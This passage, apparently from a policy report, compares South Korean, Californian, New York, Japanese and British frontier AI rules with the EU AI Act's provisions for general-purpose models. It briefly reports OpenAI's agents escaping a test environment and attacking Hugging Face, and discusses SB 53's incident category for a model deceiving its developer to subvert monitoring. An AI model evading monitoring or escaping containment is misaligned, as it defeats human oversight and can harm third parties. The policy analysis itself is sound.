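The fine also does not apply directly to breaches of the duties on large models. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea’s Framework Act on the Development of AI*, it applies to operators that fail to notify users, fail to appoint a representative, or disobey a ministerial order to stop or correct something. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore first receive an order, and would risk a fine only by ignoring it. Obeying an order to suspend a service could cost a company far more in lost business than the maximum fine of 30 million won for ignoring it.

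The ministry announced a one-year grace period from January 2026, during which it would not impose even these fines and would investigate only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. The EU's model rules also had a first year without fines, but the EU wrote that delay into the law, whereas Korea's is ministry policy. A lawmaker's bill to postpone the Act's enforcement by three years had failed to win support in committee.

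The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Provision | EU AI Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal class for general-purpose models | Yes, defined by "significant generality" and range of tasks | None; Article 32 covers any AI system that meets the decree's conditions |
| Upper tier | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add models below | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus state-of-the-art technology and broad, significant risk; no power to add models below |
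| Binding safety duties | Evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Risk assessment and mitigation, a system for handling accidents, results to the ministry |
| Documentation and copyright duties | Technical file, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content | None for large models as such; high-impact operators keep records and give an overview of training data |
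| Regulator with fines and foreign reach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; representative regardless of company size | Up to 30 million won (about €21,000); representative only above size thresholds or after a fine |

### The first year and the proposed amendments

According to Park, no Korean model reaches 10^26 operations, and Schwab and colleagues include Korea among the jurisdictions where no domestic developer had trained such a model by 30 July 2026. Park cites Epoch AI estimates that put two American models above the threshold, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. He calls such figures speculative, and they concern only the first of the three conditions. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the ministry had not found that any model met all three conditions or acted against any developer under Article 32.

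The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. The amendment of 30 December 2025 reorganised the presidential council on AI strategy and covered support for disadvantaged groups and public purchasing of AI (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). Parts of it took effect only on 21 July 2026. Another amendment cleared the cabinet on 13 October 2026 and is due to take effect in April 2027. It will require organisations to share training data that they built in government projects, with exceptions for trade secrets, personal data and copyright (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*). Its purpose is to supply developers with data, whereas the EU's rule on training content makes developers disclose what they used. Neither amendment changed the duties on large models.

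Lawmakers proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The most relevant came from Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, who argued that the Act lacked a proper safety regime for high-risk models. Their bill would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This would give Korea something closer to the Commission's power to designate models, though the sponsors cited cyber threats and the protection of critical infrastructure as their reasons. A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo would require developers to apply machine-readable marks and service companies to apply visible ones, which is closer to how the EU divides these duties.

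The presidential council told the ministry to rewrite the high-impact rules so that they protect the people affected, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Both changes would bring the Act closer to the EU's. The council also wants to exclude general-purpose models explicitly from the high-impact category, so Korean rules would mention these models, but as an exemption. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, was still complaining that it was unclear who had which duties.

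The compute threshold also has critics. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls compute a poor predictor of risk and recommends that Korea's AI Safety Institute test models after release instead. Park wants the threshold reconsidered because it counts only training compute, and a model's capabilities now depend heavily on the compute it uses while answering.

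South Korea shows little sign of broadly tightening its AI rules. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in September 2026 that Korea was in no position to slow its AI development. On 6 November the council adopted a policy of amending the Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. The council also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

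### Verdicts on the five provisions

Korea copied none of the five provisions from the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

- A separate legal class for general-purpose models is absent. Article 32 applies to AI systems of any kind, so a very large weather model could in principle fall under it. ECIPE's *Korea’s New AI Law*, which disputes that the Act is Brussels' offspring, also notes that it has no distinct obligations for general-purpose AI.
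- The upper tier is parallel, and this is the closest call. Both laws count cumulative training compute, and both count only floating-point operations, whereas the American order also mentioned integer operations. That may be a trace of the EU text. But the number is American, the Act lacks the term "systemic risk" and the power of designation, and Park credits California. Cumulative compute is also the obvious thing to measure.
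- The binding safety duties are parallel. They overlap with Article 55 on risk assessment and mitigation, which the Hiroshima code had already put in nearly the same words, and they lack its explicit requirements for evaluation, cybersecurity and reports of individual incidents.
- The documentation and copyright duties are absent. The record-keeping rules for high-impact AI probably owe something to the EU, but they depend on how someone uses a system, and Articles 31 to 35 do not mention copyright.
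- The regulator with fines and foreign reach is parallel. A small fixed fine has nothing in common with a percentage of worldwide turnover, and the thresholds for appointing a representative follow Korean privacy law. Any EU influence on that older law would come from the GDPR.

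## California's SB 53 and the other American laws

Siegmann and Anderljung had thought EU-like AI rules were most likely to enter American law in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based. In September 2025 the state adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Like the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, SB 53 regulates the developers of very capable models rather than particular uses of AI.

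### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. In 2024 the legislature passed his stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

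Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The EU's high-risk rules are based on similar distinctions, so his objection could have led California towards a law on uses of AI.

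Instead, Newsom asked three senior academics to advise on guardrails, and their working group focused on frontier models. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out in June 2025 and did not endorse a particular bill. It discusses the AI Act several times, mostly with approval. It says that any new Californian transparency rule should take account of overlapping rules in other jurisdictions and harmonise with them where appropriate, to spare companies duplicate work.

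In the report, Bommasani and colleagues praise the EU most for how it decides which models belong in the upper tier. They advise against using training compute alone to decide which models to regulate, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model and because algorithms keep improving. They cite the AI Act as a more flexible design, since the Commission can also use other criteria, such as a model's number of users.

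Under the EU's AI Act, most safety information goes to regulators. The report often favors publishing it instead, because journalists, academics and citizens tend to notice technological harms before governments do.

Two reviewers of the report's March 2025 draft, Markus Anderljung and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were also helping to write the EU's Code of Practice at the time. California and the EU could therefore have got similar ideas from the same experts, without either copying the other.

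Wiener reworked SB 53 after the report appeared. A California State Assembly committee analysis of a mid-2025 draft describes audits starting in 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The final law has no audits and a threshold of $500 million. It also leaves out SB 1047's liability for harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener advertised this change on social media with the words "No liability". The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

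While SB 53 was on the governor's desk, Senator Scott Wiener's office mentioned the EU in *What They Are Saying* only to contrast the AI Act with the bill. It argued that the Act makes companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires less detailed disclosures but makes them public. The office said the bill instead took its content from the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and turned them into law.

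### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

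Every frontier developer must do the following:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- refrain from punishing or silencing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations.

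Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework in which they explain, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased model weights. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally.

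SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The EU's list of systemic risks also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and it has no minimum number of victims.

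Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, reduce its risks and secure it adequately. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches such tasks, and penalises it for breaking its own rules. A vague framework is harder to violate, although critics can see how vague it is. The EU Code also relies on frameworks that companies write themselves, but the AI Office can assess whether a framework is good enough to satisfy Article 55.

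Like Wiener, the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The contrast holds for safety documentation but not for all the EU rules, because the EU requires companies to publish a summary of training content. California also lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

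SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The AI Act protects whistleblowers too, through an older EU directive that covers many areas of law.

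The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against tests based on company size, noting that DeepSeek showed a small company could build a hugely influential model.

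California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. The California Governor's Office (2025) said the recommendations would draw on international standards. Under the statute, the department must take account of thresholds in those standards, but it must align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

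### Which incidents count

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice gives signatories between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of incident.

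The larger difference is in what counts as an incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-part test for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They applied it to ten cases, ranging from a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude to an alleged plot involving the poison ricin, and used the results to look for gaps in the EU and Californian rules.

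The AI Act and SB 53 both define incidents mostly by harm that has already happened. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Three of SB 53's four categories of incident require an injury, a death or a realised catastrophe.

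The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It applies before anyone is hurt, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Wiener's office called this duty a "world-first". Gomez and colleagues partly support the claim, since they found no other trigger in either law that clearly applies without confirmed harm.

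The following table applies the two sets of rules to four invented cases.

| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report required | Signatories of the Code must report it; under the Act alone it depends on the harm |
| A model acting alone causes $200 million of damage to a company's property | No report required, because the loss is below $1 billion | Probably reportable as serious harm to property |
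| A model in ordinary use deceives its developer's monitoring, which raises catastrophic risk but causes no harm | Report within 15 days | Not clearly reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model, and someone suffers a minor injury | Report within 15 days | Reportable only if the harm is serious |

The first row needs a qualification. Gomez and colleagues write that stolen weights count in California if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, but they quote the definition in the law's whistleblower chapter. The definition that governs reports to the state leaves out property damage. An employee could therefore have legal protection for raising a theft that the company does not have to report.

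Neither law adds up small harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people used to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image comes near California's thresholds, and the statute has no category for harm to dignity. The EU's fundamental-rights category might cover the images, but a developer would first have to work out which legal obligations apply and what would breach them.

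The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow the Californian definition is. It caused no deaths or injuries and less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but the company would have had to report this only if the agents had deceived it, catastrophic risk had materially increased, and the evaluation had not been designed to elicit the behaviour. The last condition is arguable because the evaluation tested hacking.

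From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so California's incident reporting is about as private as the EU's.

### Training data and AB 2013

SB 53 doesn't deal with training data or copyright. In 2024, California had already passed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. According to the official digest in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the requirement began on 1 January 2026 and covers systems and services released to Californians since the start of 2022.

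California's AB 2013 is the closest American counterpart to the EU's public summary of training content, and Bommasani and colleagues describe the two as similar. AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It has no compute threshold or minimum revenue, so it covers many companies that SB 53 does not.

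A developer that trained on copyrighted books can comply with AB 2013 by disclosing that its data include copyrighted works. The EU would also require it to have a policy for respecting rights holders' opt-outs and to give technical information to businesses that build on its model, neither of which AB 2013 requires.

xAI, which had refused to sign the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU Code, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. Its objection to disclosing training data was evidently not confined to European rules.

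### OpenAI's request to accept the EU Code

A month before SB 53's final passage, OpenAI proposed a way to give the EU rules legal effect in California. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed either "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025).

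Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that a state could not match the testing capacity or security expertise available nationally. OpenAI had recently announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would have had little or nothing more to do under its own proposal.

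The letter is an unusual version of the lobbying that Siegmann and Anderljung imagined, in which companies bound by EU rules seek the same rules at home. OpenAI instead wanted its European compliance to replace duties at home, and it asked the state to exempt smaller developers. If California had agreed, it would still have given an EU document legal force, a clear instance of the legislative route.

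The final law accepted much less:

- It does not mention the EU or its Code. The Office of Emergency Services may recognise only federal laws, regulations or guidance documents.
- Recognition covers only the section on incident reporting. A company still has to publish its framework and transparency reports.
- The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.
- Signing up is not enough. A company that chooses the federal route and then fails to meet the federal standard violates the Californian law.

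A developer can still use its EU paperwork in California. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates international standards and industry best practices, and one document can serve both regulators, as Anthropic's does. But the developer must meet SB 53's own requirements.

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law that would require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating models, and to have stricter cybersecurity throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told him that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might be necessary anyway.

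These changes would bring SB 53 closer to Article 55. But OpenAI's stated reason was the need to raise safety and security standards across the industry, and its own incident is enough to explain the timing. If California adopts the changes, the resemblance to Article 55 will be weak evidence of European influence.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. Its rules on safety incidents differed from SB 53's. They tied incidents to a "critical harm" standard of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and gave developers 72 hours to report them.

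Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it. She said that it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the two states. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) confirms this for one central provision, the definition of an incident. The final version replaces New York's earlier definition with California's "critical safety incident". Hochul's statement and the matching text are together the best evidence of copying available for any law in this comparison, and they suggest that New York copied from California.

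New York kept some differences. Developers still have 72 hours to report, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an AI oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which gives New York a more specialised body than California has. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois added audits in its own frontier law, SB 315. The AI Act requires no outside audit of models, so this addition did not bring the law closer to the EU's rules. Audits had appeared in earlier American bills, including SB 1047 and the mid-2025 draft of SB 53, and Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois with annual third-party audits. California returned to audits in 2026 with separate laws.

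The sponsors of these laws also work together, so they can take ideas from each other without going through the EU. In September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly called on AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with independent verification. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, credits the three with writing the country's strongest state laws on frontier AI.

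Colorado's 2024 law resembled the EU's AI Act more clearly than any other state's did, but the resemblance was to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, not those for general-purpose models. It gave developers and deployers of high-risk systems a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect.

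### The federal government

The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state AI laws than on writing a national one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. He singled out Colorado's law for criticism in the order.

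An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned on 1 January 2026. Congress could override the statute, which says it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put forward the most demanding federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. That would go further than the EU, which does not require a government test before a model goes on the market.

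Congress had not passed this or any other frontier safety law when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is not a binding safety duty, wherever its terms came from.

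### Verdicts on the five provisions

California's law is closer to the EU's than South Korea's is on one provision, the legal class. Its other four provisions most likely come from American sources.

SB 53 adapts the EU's separate legal class for general-purpose models. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a "wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 used both phrases, in the same order, in its definition of a foundation model. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, and their definition mentioned broad data and a wide range of tasks, but not "generality of output" or the odd word "distinctive". The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the wording may have reached California through another document.

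The EU's influence here is limited. California borrowed from the European Parliament's definition of a foundation model, which EU negotiators replaced before the AI Act became law. California also changed the category's legal effect. The EU imposes duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, while SB 53 imposes none for a foundation model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

California's upper tier parallels the EU's, which is set by compute or designation. Its compute threshold and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" both match the American executive order of 2023. California's rule for counting compute includes fine-tuning, as the EU's does, but it names reinforcement learning and omits the generation of synthetic data. California's law gives no one the power to designate a model below the threshold. The governor's own experts had praised the EU's flexibility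 three months earlier, so the absence of this power is more significant than if nobody in Sacramento had known about it.

SB 53's binding safety duties for developers arose in parallel with the EU's. In the statute's findings, the legislature said that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and that the law was needed because not all of them reported enough. Wiener's office gave the same account. The EU Code also drew on those frameworks, which explains much of the resemblance. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents also appears in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but deadlines of that length are too common to prove that California borrowed it.

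**The documentation and copyright duties are parallel.** AB 2013 covers much of the same ground as the EU's summary of training content. It passed after EU negotiators had agreed on the EU requirement, which may have influenced it, but no distinctive wording or statement by its drafters establishes that it did. Neither Californian law requires developers to have a copyright policy or to inform businesses that build on their models, as the EU does.

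SB 53 parallels the EU's rules in providing for public enforcement, fines and reach over foreign developers. It relies on ordinary tools of state law, namely a capped civil penalty and a lawsuit by the attorney general. Its definition of a frontier developer includes foreign companies, but it does not require them to appoint a local representative, and it does not give any state body the AI Office's power to demand access to a model. For a company just above California's revenue threshold, the maximum fine is €15 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

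## Japan's law without penalties and Britain's missing frontier bill

Japan's parliament passed its first general AI law on 28 May 2025, five months after South Korea's. The law is usually called the AI Promotion Act in English, which is accurate because most of its 28 articles are about what the state should do to help research and business. The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025 and sets no fines.

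### The Act and its duty to cooperate

Article 2 defines AI-related technology as technology that artificially reproduces human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement. A spam filter and a frontier model both fit this definition, and no later provision of the Act distinguishes between them.

Article 7 gives two duties to companies that develop AI products or use AI in their business. They must try to actively use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. Only the duty to cooperate is worded as a real obligation, but the Act doesn't specify what cooperation involves or attach any consequence to refusing it.

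Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it collects information about AI, analyses cases where improper development or use has harmed people's rights or interests, and gives companies guidance and advice based on the results. This is closer to a power to do research than to the power to investigate that English summaries often describe, since officials get no right to enter premises or compel a company to hand over documents.

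If a frontier developer refuses a formal request to explain how a model escaped from a test, the EU can fine it for the refusal. In Japan, the government can ask again and tell the public what it knows. When the bill was before parliament, the Japanese press reported that telling the public might include naming companies that behaved badly.

A headquarters led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member, draws up a basic plan for AI. The first plan, from December 2025, was limited to promotion and guidelines. The Act also provides for a later review, so a future government could add penalties to the existing law.

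### Why Japan left out penalties

An expert panel's report of February 2025, which informed the bill, recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary guidelines, and legislating only where companies' own efforts would not be enough. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, defended the lack of penalties by arguing that existing laws already applied to crimes committed with AI and that heavy regulation might hold back innovation. The government wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

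The Japanese government also thought the country was behind on AI. A 2024 government white paper found that about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. This gave the government reason to worry more about people not using AI than about the strongest models, although those models were still a reason for concern.

These arguments apply to strict new rules from anywhere, as an earlier Japanese draft shows. In February 2024, a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law under which the state would designate the developers of large foundation models. They would have had to run internal and external tests for serious risks, share information about risks with the government, protect unreleased model weights, and publish their models' capabilities and limits. Breaches would have carried penalties.

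The draft's seven duties closely follow the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American AI companies in July 2023. Its designation, binding safety duties and penalties also resemble the EU's upper tier, on which negotiators in Brussels had agreed two months before the draft. Japan's government then chose a bill without any of this. The frontier rules that Japan considered and dropped were therefore mainly American in content, which weakens the explanation of Japan's Act as a rejection of Brussels.

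### Guidelines and government purchasing

Most of the practical instructions are in documents outside the Act. In April 2024, the economy and communications ministries published their AI Guidelines for Business, which give separate advice to companies that develop AI, provide it as a service or use it in their work. Another part, for developers of advanced systems, incorporates the code from the Hiroshima process, which Japan had led as chair of the G7. The government added a general guideline under Article 13 of the Act in December 2025. Japan therefore has something like an upper tier for advanced systems, but it is voluntary and came from the G7.

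Government purchasing gives some of this advice more force. In May 2025, the Digital Agency issued guidelines for ministries that buy or use generative AI. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, checks whether a planned use is high-risk, and uses a checklist when choosing a supplier and writing the contract. High-risk projects go to an advisory board for comment. Courts can enforce contract terms, so a company selling to the state may have firmer duties than the Act gives it.

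These duties apply only to products the state buys, so a developer that doesn't want a government contract can ignore the checklist. They are closer to the EU's requirement that developers give information to businesses building on their models than to its rules on systemic risk, because the buyer mainly wants to know whether the product is suitable and how the supplier handles data.

### Whether companies obey guidance anyway

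Defenders of the Japanese approach argue that companies do what ministries ask even when no law compels them. Japan has a long tradition of *gyōsei shidō*, or administrative guidance, in which a ministry informally asks a company or a whole industry to act in a certain way. Companies have usually complied because they deal with the same officials for years, need permits and subsidies from them, and don't want a public dispute.

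The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 limits this practice by making compliance with guidance voluntary and forbidding officials to treat a company worse for declining. Japan's Supreme Court had already ruled in 1985 that a local government could not keep withholding a building permit to enforce its guidance once the applicant had clearly refused to comply. A company's reasons for obeying are therefore mostly practical, and they are strongest for a Japanese company in a licensed industry such as banking or telecommunications.

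They are weaker for an American frontier developer, which doesn't need a Japanese licence to release a model and may not care much about one ministry's goodwill. Two cases show how hard it is to tell whether guidance works on such companies.

In October 2025, Kiuchi said the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, after users of its video generator Sora 2 had made clips with well-known Japanese characters. Another minister suggested that the government could take measures under the AI Promotion Act if the company didn't act. But OpenAI had announced about a week earlier that it would give rights holders more control, and American film studios were complaining too.

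In January 2026, Japan asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and Kimi Onoda, by then the minister responsible, said the government would consider every option, including legal ones. X restricted the feature that month. Britain, the EU and several Asian governments were also pressing X, some with the power to fine or block it, so Japan may have benefited from the threat of penalties elsewhere.

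Neither case involved a test for dangerous capabilities or a decision to delay a model. Guidance works best when the request is easy to meet and the company faces public embarrassment, as in both of these cases. A ministry would be asking for much more if it wanted a developer to postpone a release by three months.

### Britain's promise of binding rules

Britain began from a similar position. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government rejected a new AI law for the time being and gave existing regulators five principles to apply. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour instead promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

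Labour won the July 2024 election, and in that month's King's Speech the new government said it would seek appropriate legislation for those developing the most powerful AI models, but it did not name a bill. The speech did name a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government used two years later for its only legislative proposal on AI agents.

Labour's promise covers much the same companies as the EU's upper tier, but its source was domestic. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would turn the existing voluntary agreements with developers into law and make the government's AI institute an independent body. Companies had made those agreements at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which Britain organised or co-hosted. If Kyle's bill had passed in that form, its safety duties would probably have counted as parallel to the EU's.

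The bill did not appear, and the reasons changed:

- In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed it because they wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration.
- In June 2025, the same newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also deal with copyright.
- At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports.

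Narayan said a bill was unnecessary because Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, called this an overstatement. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil lawsuit by the owner, which is different from a ban on training.

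Even a strict British copyright law would do little about models trained abroad, which are the ones people in Britain use. In the leading British case, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A safety law covering models placed on the British market would apply wherever they were trained.

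Copyright is also the one subject on which Britain openly debated an EU-like rule. In December 2024 the government consulted on letting developers mine published works unless the rights holder had opted out, which is how EU copyright law treats commercial data mining. Artists and publishers objected, and ministers later backed away from the plan. The House of Lords repeatedly tried to amend a data bill to require disclosure of training material, but the government used its Commons majority to keep the requirement out. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that AI and copyright dominated the last exchanges between the two Houses.

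### Testing by agreement

The institute that Kyle wanted to put on a statutory footing is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which took part voluntarily.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights stressed this weakness in September 2026. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, carried by Wired-Gov, notes that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that the institute has "no statutory power". Regulators also cannot test a system before its release or stop the release if the risk is unacceptable.

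The next month, a ministerial statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), reported that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government to retain the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks, held at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, succeeded, and the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon among others. But this access depends on agreement, and a regulator with a legal right to it would not have needed to negotiate or to involve Washington.

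The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, while the EU's AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety before its powers took effect. Unlike the EU office, the institute has no legal powers. The British arrangement may find more problems when companies cooperate, but it is less useful when a company doesn't want to, which is presumably when the government would most want to investigate.

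The independent scientist Lord Tarassenko tried to change this by proposing three amendments on statutory powers for the institute to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Supporters cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### The announcement of 12 October 2026

Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government would use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in more of its own systems. Two pilots in 18 departments had already found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses. The government would also plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and explore how British hardware expertise could help verify what developers claim about their models. It was considering changes to the cyber bill so that organisations would understand loss-of-control risks better and report near misses.

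None of this required developers to assess a model or make it safer. In the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan asked them to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Article 55 makes part of that request a legal requirement in the EU. Narayan also said "We will legislate wherever necessary", which leaves open whether the government will legislate.

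Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in early September that ministers were already exploring a stronger measure, restricting access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

### The clause in the cyber bill

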